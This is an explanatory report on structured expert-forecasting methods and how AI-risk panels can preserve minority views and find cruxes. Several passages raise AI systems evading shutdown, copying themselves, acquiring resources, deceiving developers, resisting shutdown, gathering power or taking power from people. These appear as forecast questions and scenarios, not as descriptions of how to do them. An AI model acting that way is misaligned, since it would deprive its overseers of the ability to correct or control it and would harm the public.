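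Accounts of the Delphi method differ on whether panels are supposed to agree. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, listed the method's defining features as anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the answers, and wrote that organisers make no particular attempt to reach unanimity. He considered a spread of opinions on the last round normal and thought that accepting it reduced the pressure to conform. von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, also holds that consensus is not the technique's aim, though researchers have devised many ways to measure it. An organiser who keeps adding rounds until the panel agrees is in effect treating consensus as the aim.

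Helmer's rules partly protect a minority scenario. In the earlier panel of ten, where eight members forecast 1% and two forecast 40%, the median and both ends of the middle range are 1%, so the feedback after the first round would not show that anyone disagreed. But the two dissenters are outside the range, so they have to write down their reasons, which everyone reads in the next round. The organisers could reveal the disagreement sooner by including all ten forecasts, anonymously, in the first round's feedback.

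The same rules also make dissenting more work than agreeing. Only members outside the middle range have to write anything, and a busy member can avoid this by moving to 1%. Helmer noticed that people without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their estimates and defended them. He saw this as an advantage, but it puts minority scenarios at risk, because someone may be unsure of a 40% forecast and still know a fact that the others need. The simple remedy is to ask everyone for reasons, including members who agree with the majority.

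Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that members still tend to move towards a visible consensus, and that they may read a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even though it is a poor guide to expertise. They recommend giving members fuller reasons, so that members have more than the numbers to go on.

### Procedures that don't aim for agreement

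Some Delphi panels split into two schools of thought. Helmer thought more rounds might uncover the cause of the split, and that the exercise was useful even if they didn't, because it made each side's reasoning clear. Murray Turoff made this clarification the purpose of the policy Delphi, which he proposed in 1970 and described again in *The Delphi Method*, the 1975 handbook he edited with Harold Linstone. The organisers look for the strongest opposing cases on a policy question. Members propose options and arguments, rate the options for desirability and feasibility, and rate the arguments for importance and validity. Then they examine why their ratings differ.

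Rating a claim's importance separately from its likelihood would help an AI panel too. Suppose all the members think that whether AI can automate AI research is very important, but half are confident that it will by 2030 and the rest are confident that it won't. The organisers have then found a crux and know what to ask about next. If members instead disagree about whether the claim matters, more evidence about automation won't resolve their disagreement.

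Steinert's *A dissensus based online Delphi approach* (2009) presents a similar method for exploratory research. Organisers use the online rounds to find out how widely expert opinions vary and why. Turoff and Steinert wanted to map disagreement, so their methods don't have to end in a probability. A panel that needs one has to ask for it separately.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) produces a probability without asking experts to agree. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* sets out the steps. The organisers recruit a diverse group, and each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The organisers then show the group the anonymous estimates, and a facilitator leads a discussion in which members compare evidence, look for reasons they might be wrong and check whether they have understood the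 question in the same way. Each expert then makes a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

IDEA also asks each expert for a lowest and a highest plausible value before the best estimate. Hanea and colleagues admit that for one-off events, such as the arrival of AGI, it is hard to say what lower and upper bounds on a probability mean. They would use only the best estimate in the analysis but still ask for the bounds, because this makes people think about how they could be wrong. They call this intuition sensible but insufficiently tested.

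The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private judgements but ends with one shared answer. Each expert describes a full probability distribution, for example by giving a median and quartiles for the year in which AGI will arrive. The facilitator shows the group all the curves, and the experts discuss them. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. This makes agreement easier, because a dissenter can accept that the observer would be less convinced than she is without giving up her own view. The observer should also give her arguments some weight, so the shared curve may keep a tail for her scenario. But the final result doesn't include her own view after the discussion, unless the organisers ask her again.

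| Procedure | Anonymity | What members see between estimates | Is agreement the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Throughout | Median, middle range and reasons from outliers | At first yes, later no |
| Policy Delphi and dissensus Delphi | Throughout | The range of positions and the arguments for each | No |
| IDEA | For the estimates but not the discussion | All estimates, followed by a discussion | No |
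| SHELF | Only before the discussion | All distributions, followed by a discussion | Yes |

### How accurate the procedures are

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi was more accurate than an average of separate individual judgements in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Delphi's record is good, but these counts don't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original, which makes the results hard to generalise to a panel of specialists who exchange arguments about the distant future.

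Delphi had a smaller advantage in a later experiment. For *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) recruited 227 people and formed eleven groups for each method. In a nominal group, members write down estimates before and after a structured discussion. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out according to the answer. The groups estimated percentages for ten factual questions. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi did better than meetings on two questions and equally well on the other eight. It also did better than a simple average of the members' first estimates.

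Part of Delphi's benefit may come from answering twice. Dalkey's 1967 paper describes an experiment in which 23 people answered twenty factual questions, saw feedback from the group and answered again. Another 11 people were asked to reconsider their answers without feedback. Their second answers were just as accurate, and on most questions converged about as much. So a panel may converge between rounds because its members have thought harder, not because they have influenced one another. An organiser can check this with little effort by asking a few members to revise their answers before they see any feedback.

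Dalkey also compared questionnaires with structured discussion, using ten graduate students. The questionnaires were, if anything, slightly more accurate, although he had expected discussion to do better because people can exchange more information face to face. The median of the students' first anonymous guesses would also have been more accurate than the consensus they reached after discussion. In the questionnaire groups, answers were better in the second round than in the fourth and last. Dalkey could not tell whether the students had become tired or had already exchanged everything useful. The experiment was tiny, but it gives organisers little reason to hold four rounds instead of two.

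Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a study from RAND, where Delphi originated, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. The experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed partly answer this criticism by showing better accuracy on short questions, but they can't answer it for forecasts about 2040.

#### Towards the majority or towards the truth

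If members change their estimates only because they see a majority, Delphi slowly produces conformity. Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) found some evidence of a better process. In his experiments, people changed their estimates more when they were further from the group's median, but also when they were further from the true answer, which they did not know. A natural explanation is that people with poor information are less attached to their guesses. Estimates in Becker's networks improved in the same way.

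In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found much less movement in an experiment with 252 people. They asked ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants gave an answer, a reason and their confidence, then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two thirds of which always contradicted their own. Even in the condition with the most movement, participants changed only slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes from wrong to right roughly balanced changes from right to wrong, so the forecasts became no more accurate.

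This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the experimenters showed every participant a majority against their answer, even when that answer was right. In a real panel, the majority on questions like these would more often have been right, since most participants began with the correct answer on eight of the ten questions. Fewer participants started out wrong, but they made about as many changes as those who started out right, so they must have changed their minds more readily. Participants had some sense of when to change their answers, but the feedback misled too many of them for that sense to help.

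Other results complicate an organiser's job. Less confident people were no more likely to change their minds. Giving participants three different arguments for each side instead of one had no clear effect on accuracy. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-mindedness did change their minds more often, but this did not make them measurably more accurate. On one question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better, because good arguments supported an outcome that didn't happen.

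#### Tests of IDEA and SHELF

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested IDEA on geopolitical forecasts and report that it performed well. In their 2021 review, Hanea, Hemming and Nane add that experts in several IDEA exercises stayed close to their first estimates unless they heard a good reason to change them, and that discussion sometimes improved individual estimates and usually improved the group's. These results are encouraging for organisers who want to protect minority views. But people who developed or use IDEA ran most of these tests, and the answers to the questions became known within a reasonable time.

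There is very little evidence on SHELF. The 2021 review cites only one study of its accuracy, in which three experts' shared judgement was better than their individual estimates. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no experiment large enough to show which of the main protocols is best. They also found no good evidence on how much facilitators influence a group, or on whether training experts in probability improves their judgements.

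An organiser therefore can't choose between IDEA and SHELF on accuracy, but IDEA has a practical advantage for minority scenarios. It ends with a separate number from every member, which organisers couldn't recover from the shared distribution that SHELF produces. They can still average the separate numbers.

### Appointed and genuine dissenters

None of these procedures helps if every member holds the same view, but an organiser can ask someone to argue against it. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticises the group's plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate before the group decides.

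In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus discussion, using groups of MBA students solving a business case. Raters judged that the groups using either method brought better assumptions into the open and made better recommendations than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work together again, which matters to an organiser who wants the same people back next year.

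So organised conflict changed both the ideas raised and the final judgement. It is unclear whether it made the judgement more accurate, because a business case has no true answer and the raters could only give their opinions of the recommendations. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined experiments that compared these methods with expert advice alone. Decisions were better when a devil's advocate criticised the advice, but dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage. A panel forecasting AI would therefore lose little by using a devil's advocate, which is the simpler method.

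The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate playing a role could replace someone who believes what they say. In experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which the experimenters had asked someone to argue the same case. People who faced the real dissenter thought of more solutions, and more original ones, even when the arguments were the same. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had now considered the other side. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and others found that real disagreement also made groups of managers and employees search for information in a more balanced way, and that devil's advocacy did so to a lesser extent.

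Nemeth measured ideas rather than accuracy, but her results are a good reason to try to recruit someone who holds the dissenting view before appointing a critic. If the organisers can't find a panel member who expects rapid AI progress, they can ask an outsider who does to write two pages and answer questions. They should appoint an advocate only as a last resort, label that person's arguments as assigned, and leave any assigned forecast out of the results, since it doesn't represent anyone's belief.

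### Premortems

A premortem lets everyone criticise a plan at once. In this method, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in a 2007 article, a project team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member takes a few minutes to write down why. The team then collects the reasons one at a time. Members can criticise the plan without seeming disloyal, because explaining the failure is their assigned task.

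The evidence for the method is weaker than its popularity suggests. Klein writes that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But they counted and classified the reasons people gave without testing whether those reasons were right. Being told that the event was certain led people to give more reasons, and it mattered little whether the event was in the past or the future.

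In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic on a university campus. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing pros and cons. That reduction is useful if the students had been overconfident, but nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment could not show whether their judgements had become more accurate.

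For a forecasting panel the instruction might be: "It is January 2031 and your forecast has turned out badly wrong. What happened?" Members who said 1% have to explain how rapid progress came about, and members who said 40% have to explain why it didn't. The organisers should ask both sides because, as with Tetlock's experts, picturing an outcome tends to make it seem more likely. They should also collect forecasts before the exercise. If a member's forecast then rises without any new fact, they should treat the rise as a probable side effect of the exercise.

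### Team B

The best-known challenge to an official forecast took place in 1976. Critics had accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union, and its director, George H. W. Bush, let outsiders write a rival estimate from the same secret evidence its analysts used. Two of the outside teams studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet strategic aims. The historian Richard Pipes led it, and the organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of those aims than the agency did.

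Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. It is fair to ask whether any estimate makes that kind of assumption. The exercise changed the ideas under discussion, and the official estimate that winter was gloomier than earlier ones, although participants disagreed about how much of the change was due to Team B.

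The Team B exercise did not lead to more accurate forecasts. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. When the team found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without being noticed. In 1989 an internal CIA review concluded that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. On this point, the forecasts that Team B attacked as too low had therefore been too high.

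The design made that likely, because all the critics leaned the same way and no other team had the job of arguing that the CIA was too pessimistic. An AI panel that invites a team of worried researchers to attack its forecast should also invite a team of sceptics, and ask both for probabilities on questions whose answers will become known. Team B did keep a minority scenario alive, but the American government would have forecast Soviet forces better if it had given that scenario less weight.

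### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed analysis of competing hypotheses to keep analysts from settling on an explanation too early. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. An unlikely scenario gets its own column and stays in the table until evidence contradicts it.

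In a 2008 experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method made participants less likely to favour evidence for their preferred explanation, but only if they had no experience of intelligence analysis. A decade later, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with known correct probabilities. Half had just learned the method and had to use it. They were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate than those of analysts who worked as they liked. Adjusting the estimates to obey the rules of probability, and then averaging those of several analysts, did far more for accuracy.

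The way the method handles evidence may explain this. Suppose a panel gives rapid progress a 10% chance and moderate progress 90%, and then learns that a leading company has doubled its spending on training. The news is consistent with both scenarios, so an analyst who looks only for contradictions would set it aside. But if the news is twice as likely under rapid progress as under moderate progress, the probability of rapid progress should rise from 10% to 18%. Three independent pieces of such news should raise it to 47%, even though none contradicts either scenario. A table of hypotheses is therefore useful for making sure that the panel has discussed each scenario, but not for calculating how likely each one is.

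### A two-round schedule for an AI panel

The following schedule is closest to IDEA but adds Delphi's anonymous reasons. It takes two weeks and about five hours of each member's time. No experiment has tested this exact combination, but the evidence above gives some support to most of its steps.

| Days | Step | What the organisers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Blind forecasts with reasons | Every first forecast, with the time of entry |
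| 5–7 | Organisers prepare a packet with the reasons from both extremes | The full text of all the reasons |
| 8–10 | Members read it and ask questions anonymously | Questions and answers |
| 11 | Ninety-minute discussion | A list of facts that were new to someone |
| 12–14 | Private revision | Second forecasts and the reason for every change |

Suppose the question is whether AI progress will be rapid by the end of 2030, using a definition of "rapid" the organisers have tested on a few outsiders. In the first four days, each member writes down the lowest and highest probabilities they find plausible, and their best estimate. They then give their main reason, the best argument against their own forecast, and one relevant fact they think the others may not know. Everyone answers every part, so nobody can avoid work by agreeing with the majority.

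The packet starts with a list of all the forecasts, without names or a median. It then gives the reasons of the two highest and the two lowest forecasters, at equal length and in random order. If eight members are tied at 1%, the organisers choose the two most informative of their notes. The four writers check any shortened version of their text before it goes out, because an editor who thinks an argument is silly rarely summarises it well.

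The facilitator should have no stake in the answer. Members first discuss any differences in how they understood the question, then the facts that only one person listed, and only then what the facts imply. They don't have to reveal their forecasts, and the facilitator doesn't ask for a show of hands or summarize which way the group is leaning. If every speaker so far has taken the same side, the facilitator reads out the strongest unanswered point from the other side's notes. The meeting can end with a short premortem in both directions.

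Members then revise their forecasts in private, and everyone fills in the log, including those who change nothing. They each choose from a short list and add a sentence of explanation. The options are a new fact, a new argument, a different understanding of the question, a mistake of their own, news from outside the panel, the other members' numbers, or no change. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) show in *“Vicarious thinking” was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* that reasons can be collected on a large scale. They gathered 2,298 from people who had changed their scores between rounds of medical Delphi surveys. One important reason was "vicarious thinking", or considering the question from someone else's point of view, so the list should include that too.

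A completed log for the panel of ten might look like this:

| Member | First forecast | Second forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% | New fact: the AI system behind her favourite test result had already seen the questions |
| B | 40% | 40% | No change: nobody answered his argument about automated AI research |
| C, D and E | 1% | 4% | New argument: B's account of how automation could speed up research |
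| F to J | 1% | 1% | No change |

The mean has fallen from 8.8% to 7.2%, and the median has risen from 1% to 2.5%. Someone who saw only the mean would think the panel had become more sceptical, and someone who saw only the median would think the opposite. From the log, the organisers can see that one member dropped a piece of bad evidence and that three others gave B's argument some weight.

If A had instead written that everyone else seemed so sure, the organisers would learn very little about AI from her second forecast. They should leave that forecast unchanged, since she may be right to respect her colleagues' judgement. But they should keep her first forecast beside it and ask her whether anything she heard weakened her original evidence.

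People don't always know why they changed their minds, and some won't admit that they followed the crowd. The organisers can test the log on questions that resolve within a year by checking whether changes attributed to new facts improved accuracy more often than changes attributed to other people's forecasts.

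## Choosing near-term events that would tell the scenarios apart

At the end of the schedule above, member B still gives rapid progress a 40% chance and five of his colleagues give it 1%. Another meeting probably wouldn't change that. But the members may be able to name events over the next few years that would change their minds, and the panel can then watch for those instead of repeating its arguments.

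A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. People are poor at guessing which questions are cruxes, so the organisers of the 2023 collaboration used measurements to identify them.

### How far an answer would move one person

Call the larger event U, for example a catastrophe caused by AI, and the possible crux C. A conditional forecast, written P(U|C), is the probability of U on the assumption that C happens. Each forecaster states P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). The organisers can then work out P(U|not C), because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is, have to average to the forecaster's present view:

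P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of the crux happening at 20%. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Her weighted average forecast is 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7%, which is 1.24% + 23.76%, or 25%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% also gives his crux a 20% chance. His forecast would rise to 3.37% if it happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't, so his weighted average is 0.674% + 0.328%, or 1% after rounding.

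Both forecasters should expect their forecasts to change, although the possible rises and falls average out to zero. The concerned forecaster has a 20% chance of dropping 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of rising 4.7, an average move of about 7.5 points in either direction. The sceptic will move about 0.95 points on average. By this measure the sceptic's crux looks almost worthless, even though his forecast could more than triple.

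Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used logarithms, which give more weight to changes among small probabilities. Their measure, the value of information, is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to improve their log score. (A log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.) If the right probability is p, someone who says p instead of q gains on average

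D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the value of information is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, this comes to 0.0127 for the concerned forecaster and 0.0023 for the sceptic. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244 to her and 0.024 to him. Her crux therefore gives her about 5% of the value of certainty, and his gives him about 9.5%. The typical participant on each side got a similar share from their own best question.

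Answers to such questions can be inconsistent. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, the crux at 30% and the risk given the crux at 50% has contradicted themselves, because the last two figures imply a risk of at least 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 observations, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers to treat an inconsistency as information, because thinking about the crux may have changed the forecaster's mind. If someone first puts the risk at 10%, then gives a crux a 20% chance and puts the risk at 45% with it and 5% without it, the later answers imply a total risk of 13%. The organiser should ask whether the forecaster believes 10% or 13%.

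### How far an answer would narrow a gap

A question can matter a great deal to one member and do nothing for a disagreement. The value of discrimination measures how far an answer is expected to bring two people together. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the gap between forecasts a and b by adding what each person would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

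The value of discrimination is the gap now minus the expected gap once the answer is known:

VOD = G now − [p × G if C happens + (1 − p) × G if it doesn't]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. The answer should narrow the disagreement if the result is positive and widen it if the result is negative.

The best shared crux in 2023 was whether the evaluation organisation ARC Evals, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Some version of this question was the best one available for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs. The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking, using the study's pseudonyms.

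| Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. To combine the two, the researchers converted them to odds, multiplied the odds and took the square root, which gives a probability of about 22%. On that basis they expected the answer to close 5.35% of the disagreement, and reported that the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5. (The 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, so it makes little difference.)

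Even this small improvement would come only if evaluators don't find the abilities and Yael relaxes. If they do find them, she will be much more worried and Blake will hardly move, so the two will be further apart than before. Yael expects no narrowing on average, because a 31.5% chance of a gap of 30.3 and a 68.5% chance of a gap of 19.2 average out to 22.7, the same as the current gap. Blake expects the gap to fall to 20.9, because he thinks the finding is less likely than she does. A good shared crux therefore works rather like a bet, since the expected convergence comes from their disagreement about the crux itself.

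An organiser can look for such bets directly by asking how much each side expects the other to learn. The evaluation question ranked eighth for the sceptics when the researchers used the sceptics' own probabilities for the event. It rose to second when they used the concerned group's probabilities, and its value to the sceptics was more than a hundred times higher.

The concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would have found it reassuring that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030.

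### What has happened to the evaluations since

The May 2026 result from METR (formerly ARC Evals) for Anthropic's Mythos model measured the length of software tasks the model could complete. It doesn't show whether a model could survive outside a laboratory while people tried to switch it off. The deadline for the 2023 question is still four years away, and before then people could disagree about what counts as evading deactivation. Renting servers from several companies, so that other copies of the AI keep running when one is shut down, might be enough, or evaluators could insist on something much harder, such as breaking into a guarded computing cluster.

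Evaluators now also ask about AI that automates AI research. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress would be to speed up rapidly, and how society would be affected, given each of several hypothetical evaluation results. This exercise is useful for any panel because members commit to an interpretation before they know the result.

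Events can also provide evidence before the evaluations do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some members of LEAP took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that AI had already reached a dangerous level of capability. LEAP had asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models, so a panel relying on that question alone would have missed it.

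### Famous events, trusted friends and red flags

Many events that people argue about turned out to be poor cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group in 2023, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Several participants pointed out that growth had reached 4% before, in the late 1990s, without an alarming cause.

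One dramatic question, whether an AI system would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, has since been answered. The list included the Millennium problems, and the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, and that top forecasters had given this only a 5% chance that summer. Yet in 2023 the median sceptic had said the answer would carry no information about catastrophe, and for the median concerned participant it carried 0.29% of the maximum possible information. Organisers could now ask the 22 participants whether the news changed their views as little as they had expected.

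Each group's best question resolving by 2030 asked whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group's was whether three of five named safety researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. For the median member of each group, these questions captured 1.15% and 2.43% of the possible information, respectively.

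Such questions are easy to resolve, but they are partly circular. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters from that tournament, so they were being asked, in part, whether their own future opinions would change their minds. It is more useful to ask what event would change their peers' minds, and to add that event to the list.

The question about safety researchers was also the one most likely to widen the gap between the groups. A concerned participant called Riley, whose forecast was 30%, would drop to 15% if safety researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Since both thought safety researchers were unlikely to become less worried, the study team expected the gap between their forecasts to grow to about 33 points.

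Ranking questions by value of information has a serious drawback for protecting a minority scenario, because it multiplies how much an event would change a forecast by how likely the event is. One question described an AI system killing 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by an AI-caused event that kills 100,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. The median sceptic said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave it only a 0.25% chance by 2030. The question therefore captured only about 0.01% of the possible information for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and list them separately, without weighting them by probability. A panel should do the same, since the early signs of a minority scenario are usually events the majority doesn't expect.

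The exact order of the ranking is not very reliable. When the researchers simulated other groups of eleven by resampling their participants, the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. The sceptics' top question beat each of the others in only about three quarters of the samples.

### Conditional trees

A list of separate cruxes leaves out how events depend on one another. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that puts events in sequence. A conditional tree starts from the larger question and adds events that would raise or lower the probability of the outcome, each with the factor by which the probability would change. For example, a forecaster might put extinction from AI at 2%, say that the automation of AI research by 2030 would double the probability to 4%, and say that it would then triple to 12% if developers had to shut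 down a system that was gathering power for itself.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After giving a probability of extinction by 2100, the interviewees usually traced one path towards it through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. At each date they brainstormed warning signs, chose one and said how it would change their forecast. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, given any earlier events on the path. This helps to keep unlikely developments in view, because an event with a 20% chance after another with a 10% chance can enter the tree even though the chance of both is only 2%.

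Staff then turned the ideas into 75 resolvable questions. They replaced "AI takes power away from people" with a list of thresholds for 2030, any one of which would be enough. One threshold was AI systems preventing 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. Another was AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

Eight superforecasters rated the questions. Among those resolving by 2030, questions from the trees were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, the tree questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

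The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because people on those platforms choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction. There were also only eight raters, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The most informative question, which captured 6.3% of the possible information, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response by 2050. Such an event would give planners little early warning. They need events that come while there is still time to act, so organisers should weigh how informative a question is against how soon its answer will arrive.

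Two forecasters can also compare trees. Molly suggests that each put their own probabilities on the other's tree, which shows whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what would follow from it. Sometimes one forecaster treats as two events what the other sees as one. For example, someone who thinks the same failure of training leads AI systems to deceive their developers and to resist shutdown would learn little from seeing the second after the first, while someone who considers them unrelated would be alarmed again. An organiser therefore can't simply multiply the factors for cruxes that members judged separately.

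The method is resource-intensive, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions. Organisers can also reuse existing questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the study's most informative events, and the probability of near-extinction if each event does or does not happen.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

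A scenario can itself be the condition. In the ninth wave of LEAP, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, first if progress up to 2030 is slow and then if it is rapid. These were the median expert's answers:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
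|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the century and by more than twelve before 2030. With rapid progress, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% with slow progress.

Conditional forecasts like these keep a minority scenario visible because they don't shrink when the scenario is unlikely. Suppose a panel gives rapid progress a 5% chance and, for simplicity, expects slow progress otherwise. Its overall estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.4%. If the panel cuts the chance of rapid progress to 1%, the overall estimate falls to about 2.1%, but the 10% in the table stays the same. A reader who sees only the totals could easily miss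 that the panel had considered rapid progress.

Conditioning also separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous each pace would be, which a total mixes together. A member who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and accepts both figures in the table would put the overall risk at 5.2%. She disagrees with the rest of the panel only about the pace. Because everyone has to answer for both scenarios, members who think rapid progress very unlikely must still work out what it would mean.

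The same survey provides a near-term event to watch. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Suppose a total above $31 billion has a 50% chance under rapid progress and a 25% chance otherwise. If the total exceeds $31 billion, a panel that gave rapid progress a 5% chance should raise that to about 9.5%. Fraud can grow for many other reasons, so no single indicator will establish which scenario is under way, but several together could change the panel's probabilities substantially.

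### What can go wrong

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never happens. Prediction markets have to refund everyone's money in that case, which is one reason Alexander gives for why they have been slow to offer such questions. A forecast that depends on a scenario with a 5% chance will go unscored 19 times in 20, so the forecasts most useful for preserving a minority scenario are checked least often. Organisers can ask for conditional forecasts about more ordinary events and score those. They can also use the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues proposed, as long as they ask separately for members' own beliefs.

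The Forecasting Research Institute is trying another approach with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what would have happened under conditions that never arose the first time. They want to know how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, because about a year earlier AI systems answered these significantly worse than ordinary questions. Nobody knows how well results from the game will carry over to the real world.

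Readers also tend to treat a conditional forecast as a statement about cause. Alexander gives the example of an American election. If the Democrats win, the economy may be worse the following year, but they may have won because it was already bad. In 2023 the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 18% if the United States adopted a set of AI policies and about 28% if it didn't. That difference may partly reflect the policies' effects and partly the kind of country that would adopt them. Another participant could reasonably have put the risk higher if the policies were adopted, since governments might act only after AI had become frightening.

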